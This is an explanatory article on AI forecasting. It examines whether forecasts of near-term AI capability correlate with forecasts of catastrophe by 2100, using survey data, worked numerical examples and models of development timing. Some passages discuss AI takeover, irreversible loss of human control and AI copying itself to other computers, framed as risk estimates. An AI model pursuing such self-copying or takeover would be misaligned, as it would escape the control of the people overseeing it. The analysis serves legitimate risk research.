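# Forecasts of near-term AI progress and of long-run AI catastrophe: are they judged jointly?

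## Two kinds of forecast and five ways of judging them together

AI forecasting means attaching dates, quantities or probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence. A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do and when, such as their score on a test by a given date or the year they will match human professionals. A long-run risk forecast estimates the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by some distant date, usually 2100.

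Two natural but separate assumptions link forecasts of AI progress to forecasts of AI catastrophe. One is that someone who expects powerful AI soon should be more worried about it. The other is that someone with a good record of predicting AI progress is worth listening to about the danger. Either may be right, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### A question of each kind

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, runs a recurring survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions). The Institute also surveys the general public.

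One capability question from the spring of 2026 concerned a measure called a time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model then attempts each task around eight times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% chance of success. The 80% time horizon uses an 80% chance instead, so it is shorter.

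Forecasters of near-term AI progress find out quickly how they are doing. LEAP's forecasters, for example, had to predict the longest 80% time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

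In its next round, in May and June, the panel forecast the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, a date most of the respondents will not live to see. A catastrophe here meant an AI-related event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

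The probability depends heavily on the threshold for harm. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance to a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. A headline about "the risk from AI" could refer to either event.

### Subject and horizon

The two LEAP questions differ in both subject and time horizon. One is about capability and closes within months, while the other is about harm and closes in 2100. People who contrast "near-term progress" with "long-run risk" tend to conflate these differences, though all four combinations of subject and time horizon exist. The table gives the median expert's answer to a LEAP question of each type.

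| | A few years ahead | By the end of the century |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026: 3.4 hours | AGI exists before 2100: 80% |
| Harm | AI-related catastrophe by 2030: 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid | AI-related catastrophe by 2100: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled meaning. For this question, it meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The 80% is the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert forecast is 2050.

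Suppose a researcher finds that forecasts of next year's test scores are unrelated to forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. These forecasts differ in both subject and horizon, and either difference could explain the result. To tell which, the researcher would need a forecast from one of the other two cells in the table, such as catastrophe by 2030 or AGI by 2100.

### Extinction forecasts with a ten-year deadline

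The short-range harm cell received little public attention until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in his resignation post that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon and put his own probability that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, but he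 did not give a probability.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that same week, gave no number either. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and said that most people could die if that happened.

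Hubinger's forecast is the easiest of these to compare with the surveys because it specifies an outcome and a deadline. He gives human extinction by about 2036 at least twice the 5% probability that the median LEAP expert, even assuming rapid progress, gives to any AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Extinction is also the narrower outcome, since LEAP's definition of catastrophe requires only a tenth of humanity to die.

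Short-range forecasts of harm were not new, though. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject-matter experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2030. Hadshar, writing with the Institute, gives the median AI expert's answer as 0.02% and the median superforecaster's as 0.0001%, or one in a million. The horizon was about eight years, close to Hubinger's ten. What was new in September 2026 was that a senior employee of an AI company publicly gave a figure about 500 times the tournament experts' median.

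He is one person who chose to speak, not part of a sample. The press coverage also set his number beside estimates of different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists it with Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction, which has no date attached, and with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Nolan finds it close to the 10% that machine-learning researchers gave in a 2022 survey for severe outcomes from loss of control, but she reports no ten-year deadline for the survey figure. The deadlines "by the end of the decade" and "within the next decade" are also some six years apart.

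All these numbers are called p(doom), informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI ends in disaster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites values from effectively zero, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Axios reports that people inside an AI laboratory can give a figure of 10% simply to express enormous uncertainty. In *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, two sceptics who claim no expertise in AI say they distrust seemingly precise claims about catastrophe and want to examine the pathways and assumptions behind them. Their objection applies more strongly to the undated figures than to Hubinger's.

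NDTV quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low, but that he worries about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He added that this process is happening faster than Anthropic had thought. His risk forecast therefore rests on a capability forecast, and would presumably fail if the capability forecast did.

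### Who makes the forecasts

Most of the evidence comes from four groups of people, and the word "expert" can blur the differences between them. Two of them are AI researchers, who build and study the systems, and safety specialists, such as Hubinger and Christiano, who work on how the systems might go wrong. AI researchers may know little about the specialists' arguments. Many of the experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. The specialists probably chose their field partly because they already thought the danger was serious, which would make their average a poor guide to opinion in the wider profession.

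Policy analysts study regulation, security and the behaviour of governments, so they may be better able than engineers to judge whether institutions would respond in time. The reason to consult superforecasters is their record, but it consists mainly of short-range questions on geopolitics and economics. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI or to distant dates.

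### Medians, correlations and conditional probabilities

Surveys usually report the median because a few extreme answers barely move it. If five people put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 99%, the median is 1% while the average is about 21%.

A median summarizes the answers to one question. The median expert on time horizons and the median expert on catastrophe may be different people, and nobody can tell from the two medians whether the optimists about progress are also the pessimists about risk. Finding out requires both answers from each person and the correlation between those answers across the group.

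A correlation coefficient, written r, runs from -1 to 1. The calculation multiplies each person's difference from the group average on one question by their difference from the average on the other, then adds up the products. The sum is positive if people who are high on one question tend to be high on the other. Dividing it by a measure of the spread in both sets of answers keeps r between -1 and 1. An r near 0 means one answer is little help in predicting the other, at least with a straight line.

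A conditional probability is the chance of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Write P(C | F) for the probability of catastrophe given fast progress, and P(C | S) for the same given slow progress. If progress must be one or the other, a consistent forecaster's overall risk is

P(C) = P(F) × P(C | F) + P(S) × P(C | S).

Conditional forecasts are easy to misuse. In November 2026 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarised another of his views as a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (quoted by thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The first estimate assumes a way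 of building AI but no arrival date, so multiplying the two to get a one-in-six chance of takeover within the year does not give a forecast that Christiano made.

### Five senses of "judged jointly"

To say that people judge capability and risk jointly may mean any of the following.

1. They put both in one category. LEAP covers time horizons and catastrophe in a single panel, and a newspaper may file both under AI predictions. This is a fact about labels, and the numbers could be wholly unrelated.
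2. The answers correlate across people. Those who expect faster progress than their peers also give a higher (or a lower) risk than their peers. A single round of a survey can test this if each person answers both questions.
3. Conditional probabilities link the two within one person's beliefs. She gives one risk supposing fast progress and another supposing slow. To find out, a researcher has to put both versions of the question to her.
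4. People revise the two together. When they change their minds about progress, they change their minds about risk as well. Testing this takes at least two rounds with the same people.
5. Both draw on the same skill, so that accuracy on capability questions lends credibility to a person's view of the risk.

To study whether people revise both kinds of forecast together, researchers would need to ask the same people a capability question and a risk question, repeat both, and compare each person's two changes. LEAP repeated one question after nine months, about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, so its results show how people revised a single forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Of the participants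 who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

A deeper problem with the claim about shared skill is that forecasts for 2100 will not resolve (receive a known outcome) for decades. Researchers can check whether accurate short-range forecasters view long-run risk differently from inaccurate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the 2022 tournament as partly an attempt to do this. If the accurate forecasters had all leaned one way, that would have been a reason to listen to them, but it would not have proved that their skill extends to forecasts for 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest one reason it might not: people forecasting further ahead are in less danger of an embarrassing score, and may become freer to look for evidence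 that confirms what they already think.

### A worked example

The four hypothetical forecasters in the table agree that fast AI progress would multiply the risk of catastrophe by five, which is also the ratio between LEAP's two medians for 2100. They disagree about how likely fast progress is and how dangerous AI would be without it. The last column is calculated from the formula for overall risk.

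| | Chance of fast progress | Risk if slow | Risk if fast | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Ben | 25% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Chloe | 75% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Dev | 75% | 2% | 10% | 8% |

Ana's overall risk is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. Each person's beliefs clearly link progress to risk, but the chance of fast progress and overall risk are uncorrelated across the group. The average chance of fast progress is 50% and the average overall risk is 5%, so the four products of distances from the average are 75, -75, -75 and 75. These sum to zero, so r is 0. A surveyor who collected only the first and last columns might conclude that these people see no connection between progress and danger, when all four do.

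The zero correlation depends on the numbers chosen. Chloe and Dev, who expect fast progress, have lower baselines than Ana and Ben, which cancels the effect of that expectation. If the baselines had been 1% and 4% in both pairs, r would have been about 0.47, and with 0.1% and 10% it would have been about 0.31. Real forecasters differ by far more than that, so one might expect a weak correlation across people even if every one of them believes in a strong link.

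Suppose news of an advance leads all four to raise their chance of fast progress by 20 percentage points, while their conditional risks don't change. Ana's overall risk rises from 2% to 2.8%, Ben's from 8% to 11.2%, Chloe's from 2% to 2.4% and Dev's from 8% to 9.6%. All four have raised both forecasts, although the two forecasts were uncorrelated across the group before the news.

Finally, suppose fast progress arrives. A common way to score the original capability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. Chloe and Dev each score 0.0625, while Ana and Ben each score 0.5625, so Chloe and Dev forecast progress much better. Chloe now puts the risk of catastrophe at 2.5% and Dev puts it at 10%, and their identical scores give no reason to believe one over the other.

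## Why faster progress might or might not raise long-run risk

Other things equal, a forecaster who thinks very capable AI is close should see more danger in the next ten years than one who thinks it is decades away. It is less obvious that she should see more danger by 2100, because on either view the AI will probably have arrived by then.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, splits this century's risk from superintelligence into the chance that people build it and the chance that an existential catastrophe follows. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.) Write A for the arrival of very capable AI by some date and C for a catastrophe that it causes by the same date. Then

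P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A).

The formula assumes that weaker AI cannot cause the catastrophe. If weaker AI could help terrorists kill a tenth of humanity, the formula would need another term for that risk.

Suppose Erin and Farid each give a 90% chance that very capable AI arrives by 2100. Erin's median arrival date is 2033 and Farid's is 2047. They agree that if it arrives, there is a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe almost immediately.

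| | Arrival by 2035 | Risk by 2035 | Arrival by 2100 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 60% | 6% | 90% | 9% |
| Farid | 10% | 1% | 90% | 9% |

Erin's forecast of the risk by 2035 is six times Farid's, but their forecasts of the risk by 2100 are identical. Their dates are 14 years apart, but this doesn't affect the long-run forecast because both dates fall well before 2100.

An advance in AI would make a difference to someone who doubts that the AI will arrive this century, as some sceptics do because they expect AI to displace humans much later. If the advance raises her probability of arrival by 2100 from 30% to 60%, her estimate of the risk doubles. Erin's probability of arrival can rise only from 90% to 100%, which would raise her estimate of the risk from 9% to 10%.

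Erin and Farid can differ about 2100 only if the year of arrival changes P(C | A). Suppose the AI poses a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year it exists. Arrival in 2033 leaves 67 years before 2100 and a total risk of about 13%. Arrival in 2047 leaves 53 years and a risk of about 10%. Early arrival is worse in this example only because the question stops at 2100. The year of arrival can also change the risk in other ways, and people disagree about whether those make early arrival more or less dangerous.

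### What an extra year buys

People who think early arrival is more dangerous usually argue that it leaves less time to prepare. McAleese tries to quantify this using a distinction from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* between state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable, and step risks, which are incurred once, during a single transition. McAleese treats superintelligence as a step risk, assuming that it will either cause a catastrophe soon after its creation or be aligned and powerful enough to remove the remaining dangers.

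He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This is between the 90% or more that he thinks possible with no safety work and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which already takes into account a serious safety effort. He also guesses that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

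Waiting a year adds another year of state risk. McAleese estimates this risk at about 0.003% a year by adding up Ord's figures for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters. On these numbers, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

If his guesses are applied to the example and the risk falls by one percentage point a year from 50% in 2022, it is 39% for arrival in 2033 and 25% for arrival in 2047. If each median is taken as the year of arrival and these risks are multiplied by 90%, Erin's risk by 2100 is about 35% and Farid's is about 22%.

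The weak part of the calculation is the estimate that each year of delay lowers AI risk by one percentage point, which McAleese says is very uncertain. Progress may slow once researchers have solved the easy problems, but the field is also growing, and its experiments become more relevant as current systems become more like the future system that would pose the risk. He supposes that these effects combine to make the decline in risk roughly linear. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, a year of delay would still lower AI risk by comfortably more than the state risks add.

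Laws and institutions need time too, perhaps more than research does, because more computing power can speed up research but not lawmaking. But political conditions could worsen during the extra years, and a government that could negotiate in 2033 might not be able to in 2047. McAleese points out that a war between great powers, or merely worse relations between them, would make it harder to agree on limits to AI.

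### Delay without learning

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds both state and step risks within AI development itself. Running a model of a given ability carries a state risk, which accumulates every month. Training a stronger model carries a step risk, which depends on the size of the advance and not on its speed. Slower progress to the same level of ability therefore increases the total state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged, so delay helps only if people use the time to learn how to make AI safer.

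Gan's condition for a short pause to reduce the total danger is

m × A > w.

Here m is the proportion by which a month of safety research cuts all later danger, A is now the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current model for that month. (Danger in this formula means cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^−H.)

Gan bases the model's numbers on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group supposes that AI developers working at full speed would take 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. It puts the chance of catastrophe during that period at 75%, and Gan takes catastrophe to mean an irreversible loss of human control. At the start of the period, A is about 1.39, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause is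 clearly worthwhile. Later, the AI models are more dangerous to run and there is less danger left to prevent. From about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good.

Gan calculates that the risk would fall from 75% to 15% if developers paused for 12 months at the start and moved the computing power budgeted for capability research into safety research. This result follows from the AI Futures Project's guesses, so it isn't independent evidence for them. Gan chose m to reproduce another of the group's judgements, that a strict safety regime would lower the risk to 40%, and acknowledges that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If safety research produces nothing, m is zero and every pause adds risk.

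### Does safety research have to wait for the AI?

McAleese assumes that safety research advances with each year that passes, but it may advance mainly when researchers get better AI to study. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes racing, presents this argument for the other side. It says that more capable systems give alignment researchers something closer to the real problem to work on, and may eventually do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI progress would also slow safety research, and the extra years before AGI arrives would help little.

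Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models a version of this. Before AGI exists, researchers can only work on its predecessors, and they make moderate progress on safety. Once they have AGI, they can study it under controlled conditions, so Bostrom supposes that safety progress is very fast for weeks or months, remains fast for about a year, and then has diminishing returns. Delaying release by a year once AGI exists can therefore be worth much more than delaying its development by a year. Bostrom's slogan for this, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means developing AGI quickly and then taking time before releasing it.

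That makes the date of arrival a poor guide to the danger, which depends on whether developers stop once they get there. They may be least willing to stop when rivals are close behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead partly so that it could later use some of its lead to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that he seemed to assume China would not launch a preventive war in the meantime.

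Gan tests how much more productive later safety research would have to be to justify delaying a pause. Even if research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is still the start, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk from everything that follows. The best time moves to month 9 only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn from early models doesn't apply to the final ones. Even then, waiting only reduces the risk from 30% to 27%. However, Gan's analysis starts when AI can already do all software engineering, so the result has little bearing on the decades before that, which Erin and Farid disagree about.

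Bostrom's paper argues that launching superintelligence early could be worth the risk, not that it would be safe. He counts only the interests of people alive now, most of whom will die of ageing or disease within decades if nothing changes. If superintelligence could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of its killing everyone were below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. The two disagree at least partly about which risks are worth taking, so a survey that asked whether AI should slow down would measure that disagreement as well as any disagreement about how large the risk is.

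### Dangers that grow while the world waits

The strongest argument for early arrival in McAleese's analysis is that an aligned superintelligence might help people survive other new technologies, such as synthetic biology. Using Ord's estimates, he puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers this century at about 8%, close to the 10% for AI. If AI comes first, humanity may have to face only the AI transition without a superintelligence's help.

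McAleese does not think this settles the matter, because faster AI progress also leaves less time to make AI safe. His figures favour delay more strongly than the closeness of 8% and 10% suggests. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, whereas he expects a year of alignment research to reduce risk by one percentage point. The case for faster progress is stronger if the other dangers are about to peak, or if further safety research would achieve little.

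Economists have made a more general argument for speed. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological development across the board can raise the risk in each year and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. The world would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and would sooner become rich enough to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make exceptions for very bad policy and for cases where acceleration itself adds danger. In their 2025 revision, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

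2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage describing a model in which bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves their cumulative risk unchanged, unless the hazard rises more than in proportion to the pace, so that ten experiments in one year are worse than one a year for ten years. That exception seems a fair description of what people who worry about an AI race have in mind. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes something similar, that AI-driven growth raises the yearly chance of extinction if nobody acts to reduce it. Neither model shows which assumption is true of AI.

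Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider whether a catastrophe ever occurs, whereas survey respondents estimate the chance of one by 2100. Faster progress that brought a dangerous invention forward from 2110 to 2090 would raise the risk by 2100, even if it lowered the risk over all time or left it unchanged.

Waiting may also make the arrival of superintelligence more abrupt. If chips keep improving while AI development is paused, developers who resume will have a large stock of unused computing power, known as a hardware overhang. Bostrom thinks this could produce explosive advances in a world that had no chance to get used to weaker systems. McAleese worries more about the number of developers. Cheap hardware would let small teams, some without any safety staff, build superintelligence, and a race among many developers would be harder to police. On this view, superintelligence could be safer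 if it arrived early, because only a few rich and visible companies could afford to build it.

The overhang argument applies only to delays in which AI development stops but hardware keeps improving. McAleese suggests slowing hardware as well, which would keep the number of developers small without giving up time for safety research. The number of developers also doesn't follow from when AGI arrives. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing developers and find that the danger depends on market structure, resources and the institutions that set the balance between speed and safety, all of which two forecasters could disagree about even if they both expect AGI in 2033.

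### One category or two

If the danger comes from what AI can do, there is a case for treating capability and risk as one subject. Grey and Segerie (2025) do this in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, placing AI's harms on a single spectrum from injuries to individuals up to human extinction and arguing that more capable systems create larger risks. For example, training that improves a model's coding might also make it better at copying itself to other computers. Their chart shows risk rising with capability, though they say the curves are only illustrative.

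Estimates of long-run risk depend on forecasts of AI progress more than the reverse. A forecaster can hardly estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2100 without some idea of what AI will be able to do, but needs no opinion about extinction to predict next year's test scores. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) accordingly treats forecasts of when AI will reach various levels of capability as something that safety researchers and governments need for planning. Views about risk can also affect forecasts of progress, since someone who thinks AI is dangerous may expect governments to slow it down and so predict that it will reach those levels later.

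People who argue for two categories usually rely on a division between "near-term" and "long-term" issues that became common in AI ethics in the late 2010s. Near-term issues included algorithmic bias and privacy, while long-term issues included superintelligence. The division was partly social, because people focused on near-term issues thought the other group was distracting attention from real problems, and people focused on long-term issues thought theirs were far more important than any others.

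Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four things: capabilities (whether the AI exists today or is much more advanced), impacts (whether its effects come soon or far in the future), certainty (how well people understand the problem), and extremity (how large the harm could be). All four are matters of degree. Neither label clearly fits a current system with long-term impacts, such as biased software that could entrench inequality for generations.

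They give an example of the resulting confusion. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was not a threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument for the threat did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. In the formula, Etzioni had given a reason to lower P(A) for early dates, while Bostrom's claim was about P(C | A).

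Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote about research priorities, but their distinctions also apply to forecasts. LEAP's questions about time horizons in 2026 and catastrophe by 2100 differ in certainty and extremity as well as in subject and timescale, which adds to the possible reasons a forecaster might do well on one and badly on the other. Capability and risk are better considered together when forming beliefs about the future, because risk depends partly on capability, but separately when checking a forecaster's record.

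### What surveys should show

Each argument about timing implies a different pattern in people's answers, provided they believe the argument and forecast consistently.

| Argument | AI risk if arrival is early rather than late | Expected pattern across people |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and law need years | Higher | Early dates go with higher risk by 2100 |
| Safety research advances with AI itself | About the same | Dates matter little; expecting a pause before release goes with lower risk |
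| Hardware and rival developers accumulate | Lower | Early dates go with lower risk by 2100 |
| Aligned AI removes other dangers | Unchanged | Early dates go with lower risk from all causes combined, but not from AI |
| AI stays dangerous every year after arrival | Higher by any fixed date | Early dates go with higher risk by 2100, and the gap narrows for later deadlines |

On most of these views, people who expect the AI early should still see a higher AI risk by 2035 than Farid does, because he does not expect it to exist by then. So the link between expecting AI early and expecting more risk should be stronger for short deadlines than for 2100. If a survey found it equally strong for both, that would suggest that people think early arrival is more dangerous in itself, or that many of them doubt the AI will arrive this century. It might also mean that some people are more pessimistic than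 others on every question.

The pattern for 2100 may be weak even if McAleese is right. His guesses put Erin's risk at only about 1.6 times Farid's, and p(doom) varies so widely between people that a difference of this size could easily go unnoticed.

Asking each person for the risk under slow progress and under fast progress controls for differences between people, but the two scenarios differ in both P(A) and P(C | A). To separate them, a survey would have to ask for the risk by 2100 if very capable AI arrives in 2033 and if it arrives in 2047. Also asking for the risk within 20 years of each arrival would show how much of any gap comes from the extra years of exposure before 2100 that an earlier arrival brings.

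## What surveys of AI researchers, safety specialists and policy analysts show

Most surveys ask when human-level AI will arrive and, separately, how likely AI is to lead to disaster, and they publish only the average or median answer to each question.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences four times since 2016. Almost all the questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the answers can reasonably be compared over time. The main capability question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

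| Survey | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

These figures come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, which reported on the fourth survey in 2026. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, gives 2060 for the 2022 survey, a difference too small to matter here.)

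Respondents to the surveys also estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. This outcome differs from LEAP's catastrophe, which depends on a tenth of humanity dying. Either that many deaths or humanity's loss of control over its future could occur without the other.

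The doubling of the median overstates the change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the average answer in 2023 as 16.2%, and Portfolio gives 18.3% for 2024, a rise of only about two percentage points. Across the 2024 survey's three versions of the risk question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if a few more people had answered 8%.

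### Two medians moving together

Between 2023 and 2024, the median date researchers gave for HLMI moved closer and their median estimate of the risk went up. The medians can't show whether researchers became more worried because they expected HLMI sooner.

The median date for HLMI and the median estimate of the risk can both move as they did in the AI Impacts surveys without anyone revising both forecasts. Suppose five respondents expect HLMI in 2035, 2040, 2047, 2070 and 2090. Hana changes her date from 2047 to 2042 but leaves her estimate of the risk at 2%. Ivo, who expects HLMI in 2070, keeps his date but doubles his estimate of the risk from 5% to 10%. The other three change nothing; two of them put the risk above 10% and the third puts it below 5%. The median date moves from 2047 to 2042, and the median risk rises from 5% to 10%.

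The medians could have moved without anyone changing their mind, because AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to people who had published in 2023, not to a fixed panel. Some of the difference may come from newcomers to the field.

The totals from a single survey also don't show how the two views are related. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about both subjects. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 66% thought that AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, already existed or would within five years. The article also reports that 64% thought it very or somewhat plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

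At least 30% of the researchers must hold both views, because 66% and 64% add up to 130%. As many as 64% might hold both. If the views were unrelated, about 42% would. Playtech does not report the actual figure, so the link between the views could be positive, negative or absent. The poll was small and is mainly useful here as an illustration.

AI Impacts has both forecasts from many of the same people, so it could calculate the correlation between them, but no figure appears to have been published. In December 2024 it released a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code, which should make the calculation easier for anyone who has the individual answers. The result would cover only part of the sample, since 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the general risk question and others received different wordings.

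Such a correlation would also need careful interpretation, because the general risk question sets no deadline. An extinction caused by AI that arrives in 2090 would still count. Under the formula P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A), a researcher's date for HLMI should affect her answer only if she thinks early arrival is more dangerous in itself, or if a late date reflects doubt that HLMI will ever arrive.

A date for HLMI is also a long-range forecast, but the surveys include capability questions with nearer deadlines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that the combined forecasts gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching several milestones by 2028, such as building a payment processing site from scratch and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new work. Comparing each respondent's answers on these milestones with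 their risk estimate would better test whether expectations of near-term progress go with long-run worry.

### 2042 or 2098

The 2042 date is for machines that can do every task. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The two dates are hard to reconcile, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though different definitions and wording may explain part of it.

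Forecasts to 2100 depend heavily on which date is right. If the 50% date is 2098, HLMI has about an even chance of arriving this century. If it is 2042, HLMI has another 58 years to arrive, and the chance is presumably much higher. Someone who thinks HLMI's arrival brings a 10% risk of catastrophe would put the risk by 2100 at about 5% in the first case and closer to 10% in the second.

The choice of question could also change the correlation. A researcher who thinks HLMI is near may still expect machines to take a long time to replace judges or priests, and her worry about AI could correlate with either date. If people have no firm view and their answers depend largely on the wording, their dates are also very noisy, which tends to pull a correlation towards zero.

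Researchers' estimates of the risk also vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares AI models' answers with those of researchers, reports that the researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 100%. Even if every researcher thought that early arrival was worse, differences in expected dates could explain only a small part of this disagreement.

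### The nine in ten who did not reply

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. It removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The headline that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is based on about 760 people, or 4% of the addresses.

The majority who didn't reply may think much the same as those who did, but the survey can't establish that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the forecast dates too early. People who worry about AI may also be keener to answer questions about it. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from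 which AI Impacts draws its sample.

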